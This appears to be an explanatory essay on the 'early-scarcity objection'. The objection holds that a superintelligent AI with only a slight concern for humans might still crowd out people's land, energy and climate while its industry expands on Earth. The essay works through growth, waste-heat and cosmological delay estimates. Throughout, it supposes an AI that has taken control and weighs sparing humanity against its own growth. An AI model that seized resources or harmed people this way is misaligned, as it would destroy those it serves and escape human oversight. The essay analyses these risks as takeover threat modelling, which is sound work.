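# Early scarcity during an AI's expansion and the crowding out of human needs

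## What is the early-scarcity objection, and what does it answer?

The early-scarcity objection is a reply to a common reassurance about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. Much writing on the risks of advanced AI asks what would happen to people if such an AI gained control of the world's resources with values somewhat different from human ones. The reassurance is that the AI could eventually draw on an enormous number of stars, and people need almost nothing by comparison, so if its objective still contains any concern for people, it should be willing to leave them what they need. The objection can accept that the AI will end up with these resources and that it cares a little about people. But before it reaches the stars, the AI has to grow from an industry on Earth, using the same land, energy and climate that people depend on.

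*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) makes the case from abundance in the most detail. It estimates that spacecraft from Earth could reach 10^18 to 10^20 stars, but its economic example assumes far less wealth. An economy 50 to 75 times as large as the world's in 2017 could pay every human being $40,000 a year out of 5% of its output, and about six doublings would get it there. At still greater wealth, if a state could give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its income, it would matter a great deal whether it gave anything at all, but little whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. The paper calls this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians usually use for a very small quantity.

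Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply the same reasoning to a future that humans share with conscious software. Suppose the digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. Someone who wants the largest possible sum of well-being should find this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, they suggest, it may also be more than 90% as good as humans getting everything. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar estimate for an AI that has already taken over, in a comment under Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* He guesses that killing humanity would increase the AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth.

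Bostrom and his co-authors are mostly advising human planners, who can decide to be generous. Their reasoning carries over to an AI with flawed values only if those values still include some concern for people, which many people doubt. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters." The early-scarcity objection doesn't depend on their being right, because it applies to an AI that does care about people, but not very much.

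### Satiable and insatiable values

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) use oxygen as an example in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but once she can breathe, she stops thinking about oxygen and doesn't go home and stockpile canisters. Her desire for air is a satiable value, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies it almost fully. Keeping existing people alive and housed is also satiable. A value is insatiable if more resources always achieve more, such as the desire to make as many of something as possible.

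The term "resource-satiable" goes back at least to Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (December 2014), which proposed some fallback methods for giving an AI tolerable goals. Bostrom wrote that a little motivation to help people would achieve a lot, insofar as parts of human values are highly resource-satiable. He cited Carl Shulman's manuscript *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) for this. He also wrote that some human values don't satiate. Hedonistic utilitarians, for example, want the greatest total happiness, so they value one more happy mind equally whether ten others exist or ten billion.

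A misaligned AI's insatiable value could be one that it got from us, unlike in the stock example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. For example, an AI might learn both to protect the people now alive and to fill the universe with happy minds, but weigh the second far more heavily than most people would. Its goal can be called a reweighted objective, because it contains the same concerns as human values but gives them different weights.

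How far human interests satiate is debatable. A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to "Sharing the World with Digital Minds"*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain why a small part of the universe should be 90% as good for humans as the whole. It adds that Bostrom, in an earlier essay, thought people might find new and very expensive routes to well-being. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, raises a related worry that returns to wealth may diminish less in future, for instance if money can buy extra time. The 90% figure is therefore shaky, but the reassurance about survival depends only on the needs for food, shelter and breathable air, which do satiate.

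### Why abundance favours people

A reweighted objective can be written as

U = w·S(x) + V(R)

where x is the amount of resources that goes to people, R is the amount that goes to everything else, and w is the weight on people's needs. S rises from 0 to 1 as x approaches n, the amount that keeps everyone alive and housed, and is flat after that. V keeps rising for as long as R does.

Now suppose that the AI has a huge total T, all of it available today, so that R = T − x. Scale V so that it equals 1 when the AI spends everything on it. If V is simply proportional to R, providing for people costs n/T and gains w. The AI therefore provides for them whenever

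w > n/T.

If people need a trillionth of the total, then a weight of one billionth is a thousand times larger than it has to be. A unit of resources spent on people's needs yields w/n on average, which is far more than the 1/T from a unit spent on V, because T is so large. So the AI fills S first. At x = n the return on S drops to zero, and everything left over goes to V. If V also has diminishing returns, so that each extra galaxy adds a bit less than the one before, then meeting people's needs reduces V by even less, because it displaces only the least valuable galaxies.

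Bostrom multiplied the two kinds of value, which favors the satiable one even more. Leaving out a tiny correction term, his formula for the ordinary case is U = U₁(1 + γU₂), where U₁ may grow without limit and U₂ stays between 0 and 1. His U₂ concerned bargains between distant AIs. If it stood for human survival instead, with his illustrative γ of 0.1, the AI would give up about 9% of everything else it could achieve before it let people die. The satiable part grows in importance along with U₁, so no amount of wealth can make it negligible.

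Even so, the AI would still want more than it has. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a satiable desire for oxygen plus an insatiable desire to improve the world add up to an insatiable set of desires. In the formula, U keeps rising with R long after S has levelled off. An AI could have a thousand goals that a single power station would satisfy, but one more goal with no limit would still lead it to pursue the resources of the rest of the universe.

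Even an AI with a goal that looks modest may, in practice, have unlimited use for resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep checking that there really are 32, and if nothing else competes for the resources, it never has a reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar AI that wants one car painted red and keeps building defences in case somebody someday tries to paint it blue.

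I think it's tempting to conclude from this that an insatiable AI must take everything from people, and that doesn't follow.

The inequality above put people first even though it assumed a V that never levels off. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that leaving humanity alone wouldn't take that much of the AI's resources, though it would take some, and the AI would need a reason to do it. Any w above zero is a reason. Insatiability does mean that there will always be a rival use for every hectare and kilowatt people use. That makes crowding out possible, where one concern loses resources because another has a stronger claim on them. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chimpanzees. Many humans are fond of them and hardly anyone wishes them harm, yet both chimpanzee species are endangered because humans also want land and wood.

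### The objection

T would start small and grow during an expansion phase, which runs from the first self-sustaining automated industry until most of the AI's resources lie beyond Earth, while n would stay about the same. The inequality w > n/T omits this growth, as if all of T were available at once.

An example from Bostrom and colleagues shows how much this matters, although they use it to make the opposite point. A social planner cares mostly about consumers, who want cheap meat, and a tiny bit about animals. While the country is poor, she permits factory farming. Once it is rich enough, she discourages it, and at extravagant levels of wealth any concern for animals is enough, however small. Her weak concern therefore protects animals eventually, but the ones slaughtered while the country was poor get nothing from the later law. The early-scarcity objection is that the same could happen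 to people.

Early scarcity is the condition during an AI's expansion in which human needs take up a noticeable share of the resources the AI can use. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate how badly people might fare in it. They write that if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, that would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce. The same energy would support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. An AI that wanted as many happy minds as possible would therefore have a reason to favour the digital minds, even if it bore no ill will towards anybody.

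The objection has four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. The AI's growth starts on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that even an AI with its eye on a few other solar systems would most easily get there by extracting Earth's resources. Bostrom likewise pictures infrastructure spreading outwards from the home planet, with resources in space becoming radically cheaper as the technology matures. (If it matures very quickly, the expansion phase is short.)

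2. What people need is then a large share of the usable resources. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so needs that are trivial next to the Sun's output can be substantial next to Earth's. And people can't put off eating until the AI is richer.

3. Sparing that share slows the AI's growth. In *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares argues that burning the biosphere for energy could speed an AI up, and so let it reach galaxies that the expansion of space would otherwise carry out of range. Christiano, in his comment, thinks the by-products of rapid industrialisation, which would wreck the climate, are a much more important danger.

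4. The slowdown costs the AI more than its objective grants to people.

The objection depends mostly on the fourth premise. Let D be the share of everything the AI could eventually achieve that it loses by growing more slowly or starting later. Once growth takes time, the AI spares people only if w > D, and the tiny fraction n/T no longer matters. D is also different from the share of Earth's resources that people occupy. A patient AI with no rivals might give up half its early energy supply and lose almost none of its final total. The first three premises would then all be true, and people would still survive. Christiano holds roughly this view. He accepts that growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, but he expects restraint to require giving up only a minuscule part of the available resources, unless the AIs are impatient or at war with one another. The following sections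 test the four premises, beginning with how long the scarcity would last.

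## How long would resources be scarce, and what would run short on Earth?

The length of the expansion phase depends mostly on the doubling time, which is how long an automated economy takes to double its productive capacity. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, estimates that the world economy has doubled about every 38 years since 1750. That growth is limited partly because nobody can manufacture more workers. If AI and robots did all the work, including building more robots, that limit would disappear, and several estimates put the doubling time in that case at about a year.

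### How fast could an automated economy double?

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the growth into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work but AI directs it, for example by watching through workers' phone cameras and advising each worker. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to bring a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. They get this figure by multiplying three rough guesses: workers become twice as productive, companies run three times better, and the manual workforce doubles as office workers move into it.

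In the second stage robots replace the human workers, and factories can build everything that goes into more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time from US manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, it would need about two years to produce as much capital as it already has. Running day and night under much better management, it might need a year or less.

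Their other estimate starts from a single humanoid robot that costs about $100,000. If it works around the clock at the pace of a very good worker, it does $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. But a growing robot population also needs new factories, and building those in weeks is very expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the figure to between one and two years. They then halve it, because AI would replace the human thinking that makes up part of a robot's price.

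The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar think machines could eventually double in number in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Growth would speed up along the way, since robots get cheaper as factories make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots doubles between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

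Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough. They argue in its appendix for a doubling time of about one year but end by calling it "a few years", which is a big difference over ten doublings. The third stage has the weakest support, because although fruit flies show that something with a brain can copy itself in days, they can't build power stations.

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made a more careful estimate of the second stage. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. Let x be the list of all industries' outputs. Let A describe the inputs that each unit of output uses up, D the capital that wears out, and K the capital that each industry needs. If the economy reinvests everything and grows at a steady rate g, then

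x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

The left side of the equation is what the economy makes, and the right side is what it uses up, replaces and adds. Only one growth rate, g, gives every industry a positive output, and it is the fastest the economy can sustain. The doubling time is ln 2 / g.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the first post in Binder's 2026 series, solves this for 398 industries. It adds the cost of robots and computing, a penalty for poorer ores and some delay for construction. The result is g = 0.59 a year (doubling in 14 months) if factories run as they would in a national emergency, and 0.95 (doubling in 9 months) if they run every hour of the week. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, rounds this to one doubling a year. The calculation keeps production methods as they were in 2017. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* projects a doubling every four to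 eight months once those methods adapt to a workforce of robots.

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation and another two to double again. If it then doubled every year, the tenth doubling would come about 14 years after full automation. At the faster rates in Part 3, it would come after 9 to 11 years.

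One objection in the comments under Part 1 was that advanced chips could delay the whole expansion, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an economy needs, and that building more capacity can compensate for long lead times. The commenter wasn't convinced, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Neither had analysed chip production in detail.

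The other objection was about demand. If the economy doubles every month, a commenter asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" This is a good objection to forecasts about a market economy in which people are the customers, but it does little against the early-scarcity argument, because an AI with an insatiable value would supply the demand itself. Another commenter compared the situation to building automated factories on an alien planet where some unimportant native animals live. If the animals sit on resources that the factories need, the builder can trade with them, trick them, push them out or kill them, and output grows in every case.

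A forum user who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right. Regulation, slow adoption or a preference for consumption could all delay it, though Binder thinks restraint wouldn't last among competitors. An AI that already controlled the economy and pursued growth would face fewer of these obstacles, so the physical maximum is a better guide in that case than in ordinary economic forecasting.

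### Electricity, metals and land

Binder's maximum growth rate assumes that people consume nothing. Americans currently consume about four-fifths of what their economy makes, which could otherwise go toward building factories. If half of output went to people, the economy would double every 20 months instead of roughly every 12.

Scarcity would begin before anything physically ran out. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Electricity would be especially scarce because generating it takes so much capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* calculates how long each industry needs to produce enough output to replace its own capital, counting everything its suppliers use. Steel mills need less than three weeks, while solar power with today's panels needs about a year and a half. During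 the first few years, then, the AI couldn't quickly replace the power used to heat people's homes.

Fossil fuels would ease the shortage but harm the climate. According to Part 4, an economy that runs on today's mix of fuels could grow at up to 1.15 a year (doubling in about 7 months), against 0.48 (about 17 months) for one that runs entirely on solar electricity. Growing the economy fourfold would largely exhaust the oil, but there is plenty of coal. Naudé cites an estimate that burning all fossil fuels would release at least 5 trillion more tons of carbon, which could warm the world by 4 to 10°C. An AI expanding quickly could therefore severely damage the climate with carbon dioxide while its waste heat was still trivial. Christiano pointed to this danger, which lasts until somebody develops solar panels that are much cheaper to make.

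Metals look less threatening. Mining is about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost hardly slow growth. Copper is more of a problem. Part 1 estimates that in an economy ten times today's size, miners would be digging ore with about 0.15% copper. At around 0.1%, the metal no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, so a copper shortage wouldn't stop the AI. But nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, much of it in buildings, and an AI short of copper might find cities a richer source than the remaining ore.

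Land is harder to replace. Part 4 describes a solar panel stripped down for fast growth, a thin plastic film that machines unroll over the ground and that lasts about a year. A system like this, including storage and power lines, could double in between ten days and a month, though other industries, such as robots and chips, might well be slower. Each terawatt takes about 25,000 square kilometres, so covering all of Earth's land would yield about 6,000 terawatts, or 300 times what humanity uses now.

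Nothing grows under the film, so the panels would compete for space with farms and pastures, which cover about a third of the world's land. After seven doublings of today's energy use, panels alone would need 43% of that land area. The AI could start with deserts and could float panels on the sea, but one more doubling would raise the figure to 85%, so using deserts first wouldn't delay the competition for long.

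### Heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. This hardly matters at present, because humanity's energy use adds only about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the extra greenhouse effect from human activity adds 2.7.

Now suppose that the AI's industry starts at today's level of about 20 terawatts and doubles ten times, using fusion or some other source that releases heat the Earth wouldn't otherwise have received. It then uses

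20 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 20,500 terawatts.

The Earth absorbs about 121,500 terawatts of sunlight, so this is an extra 17%. To keep a steady temperature, the planet has to radiate the extra energy away. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, and the average surface temperature is now about 288 kelvin. The new temperature is therefore

288 × (1 + 20,500/121,500)^(1/4) ≈ 299 kelvin,

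which is a warming of about 11°C. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of doublings. It also gives the share of the world's land that the same power would take if it all came from ground-based solar panels instead.

| Doublings from today | Power (terawatts) | Land needed if all solar | Heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming if all the heat is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.3% | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
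| 5 | 640 | 11% | 0.5% | 0.4°C |
| 7 | 2,560 | 43% | 2% | 1.5°C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 85% | 4% | 3°C |
| 9 | 10,240 | more than all land | 8% | 6°C |
| 10 | 20,480 | more than all land | 17% | 11°C |
| 12 | 81,920 | more than all land | 67% | 40°C |

Waste heat becomes a problem late and then gets worse quickly. After seven doublings, it has warmed the world about as much as greenhouse gases have so far. After three more, which would take three years if each doubling takes a year, large parts of the world may be unlivable.

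In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) use the same energy balance to estimate how long a growing civilisation can stay on its planet. They take several warming thresholds from other research. Rapid warming of about 6°C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At 12°C of warming, heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42°C, the planet starts to lose its water. These thresholds correspond to roughly nine, ten and twelve doublings in the table.

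The formula probably underestimates warming. Balbi and Lingam tested it on regions where industry might release 1.2 watts per square metre by 2100. It gave at least 0.36°C of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. It also leaves out atmospheric changes caused by the warming itself, such as extra water vapour.

Balbi and Lingam point out that with exponential growth, the time to reach a heat limit depends only weakly on how much heat each unit of activity produces. An AI that cut its waste heat per unit of activity by 90% could double its activity a little over three more times before reaching the limit. That would take more than two centuries at the 1% annual growth they consider, but just over three years at one doubling a year.

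Naudé applies the same physics to superintelligence to estimate when it would reach a "lethal burden", by analogy with the size at which a tumour kills its host. He sets this at the point where the oceans boil, which requires about 220,000 terawatts of waste heat. He calculates that this would take about 26 years if superintelligence raised economic growth to 35% a year. That calculation uses 35% for energy growth too, but he intends energy use to grow slightly more slowly than the economy, at 31.5%, which gives about 30 years. Reaching 220,000 terawatts from 20 takes between 13 and 14 doublings, so at Binder's rate of one doubling a year it would take 13 to 14 years.

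Boiling oceans are a strange limit to use, because people would die long before then, as Naudé acknowledges. An AI also seems unlikely to let the oceans boil, since its own machines need cooling. The range that matters for people is from the eighth doubling to about the eleventh, where machines can probably still work but people mostly can't live. An AI could stop before reaching that range, but it would have to give up some growth.

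How soon the heat builds up also depends on the energy source. All the energy a fusion plant releases from its fuel becomes new heat on Earth. Typically at least half of that energy is lost before it does any useful work, so each unit of electricity adds two or more units of heat. Power beamed down from space also adds new heat, because the sunlight that supplied it would otherwise have missed the Earth.

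A solar panel on the ground mostly catches light that would have warmed the ground anyway. It adds heat only insofar as it is darker than what it covers. Balbi and Lingam write this as

extra heat = P × (A − Aₛ) / (1 − Aₛ),

where P is the power the panel absorbs, A is the fraction of light that the planet reflected before and Aₛ is the fraction that the panel reflects. With A = 0.3 and a perfectly black panel, each unit of absorbed power adds only 0.3 units of heat.

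That figure assumes that the panel turns all the light it absorbs into useful power, which real panels don't. If a panel turns a quarter of it into electricity, the formula gives 1.2 units of heat per unit of electricity, which is still better than fusion but no better than a good beam from space. Over ground that reflects only 15% of the light, the figure falls to 0.6. An AI that wanted to spare the climate should therefore put its panels on dark ground rather than bright desert sand, but dark ground includes a lot of forest and farmland. Panels on land also could never supply more than the limit of about 6,000 terawatts given in Part 4, so the main constraint on ground-based solar power would largely be land rather than heat.

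### How early could industry leave Earth?

Both problems would ease if the AI moved its industry off the planet early. The Moon has sunlight and metals, and industry there wouldn't displace farmland. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) cites a 1980 NASA design for a self-copying lunar factory as a sign that there is no fundamental obstacle. It also describes a self-copying space probe that Robert Freitas designed the same year. The probe's replicating part would have weighed 500 tons and taken 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it gathered fuel so slowly. Both designs deliberately assumed little new technology, so they are better evidence that such machines are feasible than of how fast they could copy themselves.

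A seed factory could at first import chips, which weigh little, and make the heavy parts from local rock. But it would depend on industry on Earth until it could do without those imports. Binder's tables list 398 industries, which gives some idea of how much the factory would have to copy. So a lunar programme would probably shorten the period of scarcity without removing its first few years.

Where the AI used the energy would also matter. If it collected sunlight in space and beamed the power down, that power would still become heat on Earth. Computing could avoid this, because a data centre in orbit can radiate its heat into space and send back only its results.

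Armstrong and Sandberg give a schedule for a far larger project: taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors orbiting the Sun at about Mercury's distance. Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels. A third of the sunlight that reaches the collectors becomes useful energy, and a tenth of that energy is used to throw material off the planet. Half the material is suitable for collectors, and it takes five years to process it and put it in the right orbit. The new collectors send power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. On these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four.

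The five-year processing time slows construction the most. With the energy figures Armstrong and Sandberg assume, one square kilometre of collectors can launch enough material in a year for over a hundred more. If processing took one year instead of five, construction would take roughly 10 years instead of 31 by the same calculation. That difference would matter a great deal to people waiting on Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg say that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop works, which is true for a swarm meant to colonise other galaxies over billions of years.

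Most of the AI's power would come from space well before the swarm was finished. To match the 20,500 terawatts that would overheat the Earth, it would need collectors covering about 7 million square kilometres, which is slightly less than the area of Australia and about one six-billionth of the finished swarm. On the original schedule, the AI would reach this point around the middle of the 31 years. Early scarcity would then be ending, because each year's new collectors would soon add more power than the AI could still get from the Earth.

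### When would the swarm darken Earth?

Sunlight is therefore the last thing to run short. If the collectors are spread evenly around the Sun, the share of Earth's sunlight they block equals the share of the sphere they cover. On Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable, most of Mercury's material leaves in the last four years of disassembly, and the collectors take another five years to reach their places. The sky would barely change for about three decades and then go dark over a few years.

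The AI could leave a hole in its collectors around the Sun to let sunlight reach the Earth. The hole would have to be much wider than the Earth, because light reaches us from the whole face of the Sun. At Mercury's distance, the rays heading for Earth fill a disc about 860,000 kilometres across, but that is only about one part in 70,000 of the area of a sphere that size around the Sun.

A gap in the swarm would soon drift out of line with Earth, because collectors at Mercury's distance orbit the Sun in 88 days while Earth takes a year. To keep Earth lit all year without steering the collectors, the gap would have to be a ring around the Sun 860,000 kilometres wide. The swarm would then lose about 0.7% of its light.

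Even the ring needs some active effort, because any collector in a free orbit crosses the plane of Earth's orbit at least twice on each lap and would have to turn edge-on to the Sun whenever it passed through the ring. Collectors that can do that could instead turn only when the Earth is behind them, which would reduce the loss back to one part in 70,000. Either method would take constant upkeep, because broken collectors drifting through the swarm would slowly dim the Earth even if nobody intended it.

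The swarm would also heat the Earth, because most of the energy it absorbs would leave as infrared radiation. If the swarm radiated evenly in all directions, an Earth behind a complete swarm would be dark but not necessarily frozen, though plants couldn't grow in infrared light. If a gap in the swarm let through all of the Earth's normal sunlight, the Earth would get nearly as much energy again in infrared, which by the formula above would warm it by more than 50°C. Even with the gap, the swarm could cover only about 9% of the sphere before the Earth warmed by 6°C, unless the AI pointed its radiators away from the Earth.

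Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, reaches a similar conclusion for a sphere made of solar cells. Life on Earth could survive only if the sphere lay outside Earth's orbit, and even then the sphere would send heat back inward. He finds that a partial sphere, at a little over twice Earth's distance from the Sun, could capture 4% of the Sun's power while warming Earth by less than 3°C. That much power is nearly 800 billion times what humanity uses today.

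## How much does an AI lose by growing more slowly?

Suppose a single AI controls the world's industry, has no rivals, and values a result a billion years from now as much as the same result today. It still has one reason to hurry, because the expansion of space carries galaxies beyond its reach every year. Its loss from delay, D, therefore depends on how much time it loses by leaving people what they need, and on how much of the universe becomes unreachable in that time.

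### From resources to delay

An economy that starts with capacity K and doubles every τ years has a capacity of K × 2^(t/τ) after t years. If the AI sets aside a fraction f for people at the start, it grows from (1 − f)K instead, and it reaches any given size later by

delay = τ × log₂(1/(1 − f)).

Setting aside half of the resources for people delays the AI's growth by one doubling time. Setting aside 1% delays it by 0.0145 of a doubling time, or about five days if the economy doubles every year. The delay gets long only when people's share is close to 100%. A 90% share delays growth by 3.3 doubling times and a 99% share by 6.6.

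People also eat and heat their homes year after year, so a single set-aside at the start may look too simple. Suppose they use a fixed amount c every year, in an economy that would otherwise grow at the rate g. Capacity then follows dK/dt = gK − c, which has the solution

K(t) = (K₀ − c/g) × e^(gt) + c/g.

The last term soon becomes negligible. From then on, the economy is practically the same as one that started with c/g less capacity and never fed anybody. So the first formula still works, with f = c/(gK₀), which is people's share of what the AI could have reinvested in the first year. If that share is a fifth, feeding people for the whole period causes a total delay of about four months. The delay is limited because a fixed need becomes a smaller share with every doubling.

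The loss stays small only if human needs stay fixed as the economy grows. If people kept taking half of a growing output, the economy would double every 20 months instead of every 12, as in Binder's estimate, and ten doublings would take almost seven years longer. People might take that much if their living standards rose along with the economy, but keeping them alive and housed doesn't require it.

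The delay also depends on when the AI starts counting. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, before robots take over the work. If human needs that would take a fifth of today's output take only a fiftieth by then, the delay falls from four months to 11 days.

All of this treats resources as interchangeable, and early on they may not be. If electricity is the bottleneck, then f should be people's share of the electricity, which could be larger than their share of output. By contrast, the AI loses almost nothing by leaving farmland alone while there is still empty desert to build on.

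### When growth on Earth has to stop

A small set-aside won't protect people from waste heat. If the AI wants people to go on living on the surface, it has to stop expanding its industry on Earth at some point and carry out the later doublings in space. Let n be the number of doublings that move. The delay is then

delay = n × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth).

Suppose an AI stops growing on Earth after the seventh doubling of today's energy use, when waste heat has warmed the world by about 1.5°C. An AI that didn't care about people might continue there until the twelfth, when the warming would be about 40°C. The first AI has to make the other five doublings in space. If a doubling takes a year on Earth and 18 months in space, the first AI falls two and a half years behind.

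Nobody knows how long industry would take to double in space. Equipment produces nothing in transit, and a fast-growing economy loses a lot of output to such delays. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* points out that at a growth rate of 0.8 a year, capital that sits in a two-year construction project forgoes more than a doubling of output. On the other hand, space has no nights or clouds. As *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* explains, an economy that runs on solar panels can't grow faster than the panels replace the energy used to make them, and a panel in constant sunlight replaces it sooner. If that advantage is large enough, industry would double faster in space than on Earth. The AI would then leave early for its own reasons, and sparing people from the heat would not slow its growth.

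The formula also assumes that industry in space is already big enough to take over. A seed factory with a thousandth of the Earth's industrial capacity would need ten doublings to catch up, or 15 years at 18 months each. But an AI that wants most of the Sun's output has to go through this start-up whether or not it spares anybody. Sparing people adds to the delay only if the AI reaches its limit on Earth before the factory has grown enough.

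n also has a ceiling. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits* estimates that solar power could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold on Earth, and another billionfold in the rest of the solar system. That is about 12 doublings on Earth followed by 30 in space. The 3,000-fold figure is ten times Binder's limit for panels on land, so 12 is a high estimate. An AI that moved all 12 doublings off the planet, at a delay of six months each, would lose six years.

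An AI would lose much less by sparing sunlight. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the Earth's share of the Sun's output at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. He compares asking an AI to spare that share to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, and argues that the man would refuse. That argument is about motives, and the AI's loss would still be very small. If its swarm of collectors doubled every year, giving up that share would delay it by 0.02 seconds. The Earth would really need a wider gap, one part in 70,000 of the swarm, but leaving that gap would delay the AI by only 11 minutes.

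Even if the swarm's infrared radiation forced the AI to stop at about 9% coverage, the AI could still launch probes to every galaxy within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the launches would need only the energy the Sun puts out in about six hours, which a swarm with 9% coverage would collect in less than three days. The AI could send the probes long before it could have finished the other 91%.

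### From delay to lost galaxies

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out what a late start costs. On the standard model of cosmology, space expands at an accelerating rate. Something that leaves the Earth now at the speed of light can therefore only ever reach galaxies that are currently within a radius R of about 16.7 billion light years. (The paper itself gives 16.5, which makes no difference here.) Each year of waiting shrinks that radius by about one light year. Since the volume of a sphere is proportional to R³, the share of it that the AI loses each year is about

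3/R = 3/(16.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Ord rounds the yearly loss to one part in 5 billion. An AI that delays by a month loses about 15 parts in a trillion. Each year of delay loses it about three of the roughly 20 billion galaxies it could reach. It would take a million years to lose 0.02% of them and a billion years to lose about 20%.

Slower probes hardly change these proportions. At half the speed of light, the AI can reach half as far, and each year of delay shortens its reach by half a light year. Ord finds very similar results for any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

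The calculation so far assumes that it matters only whether the AI reaches a galaxy, not when. Ord has a variant for an AI that has to collect starlight as it shines, so that every year of late arrival wastes a year of light. If the AI's territory grows as the cube of the time since launch, the total light it collects before the stars burn out grows as the fourth power. Each year of delay then loses a fraction 4/R of the total, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, instead of 3/R. A month's delay loses 2 × 10⁻¹¹, a third more than before.

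Even that probably overstates the loss for an advanced AI. According to Ord, stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while dropping matter into a black hole could release 5.7% of its mass as energy. For an AI with that technology, the light that escaped before it arrived would be a trivial loss compared with the matter that remained. Ord also describes a strategy of storing energy until the universe is far colder, when each step of computation would use less energy. An AI that planned to wait a trillion years before doing most of its thinking would have very little reason to mind a month's delay at the start, although other researchers have questioned whether the strategy works.

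If travel between stars were impossible, the loss would be about the same. The Sun will shine for roughly another 5 billion years, so an AI that could use only sunlight would lose about one part in 5 billion of it for each year it started late.

The table puts the two steps together, using 3/R and assuming that industry on Earth doubles once a year.

| What the AI gives up for people | Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost (parts per trillion) |
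|---|---|---|
| 1% of its starting capacity | 5 days | 3 |
| 20% of its starting capacity | 4 months | 58 |
| 50% of its starting capacity | 1 year | 180 |
| 80% of its starting capacity | 2.3 years | 420 |
| Five doublings on Earth, at six extra months each | 2.5 years | 450 |
| Twelve doublings on Earth, at six extra months each | 6 years | 1,080 |

Even the loss in the last row is only about a billionth. These figures depend on the cosmology being right, and would need recalculating if dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, turned out to behave very differently from a constant. Measurements put its key parameter within about 10% of the value the standard model assumes, and Ord expects broadly similar results if the true value is on the milder side of that value.

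### Why early resources don't compound forever

If industry doubles every year, a tonne of machinery today becomes 2¹⁰⁰ tonnes, or about 10³⁰, in a century. This calculation can make early resources seem far too valuable to use for housing.

But 10³⁰ tonnes is hundreds of times the mass of the Sun, and the AI couldn't have gathered that much matter in a hundred years. Doubling stops at physical limits. Today's energy use is about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun puts out about 4 × 10²⁶, so only about 44 doublings separate them. After that, the AI has to travel to get more energy, and the volume it can reach grows at most with the cube of time.

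Suppose two AIs are identical except that one starts with half as many resources, and both double their resources every year. While both are growing, the poorer one always has half as much, and the absolute gap between them keeps widening. Then the richer one reaches the limit and levels off, and the poorer one reaches the same limit a year later, so the only advantage of the extra resources is getting there a year earlier.

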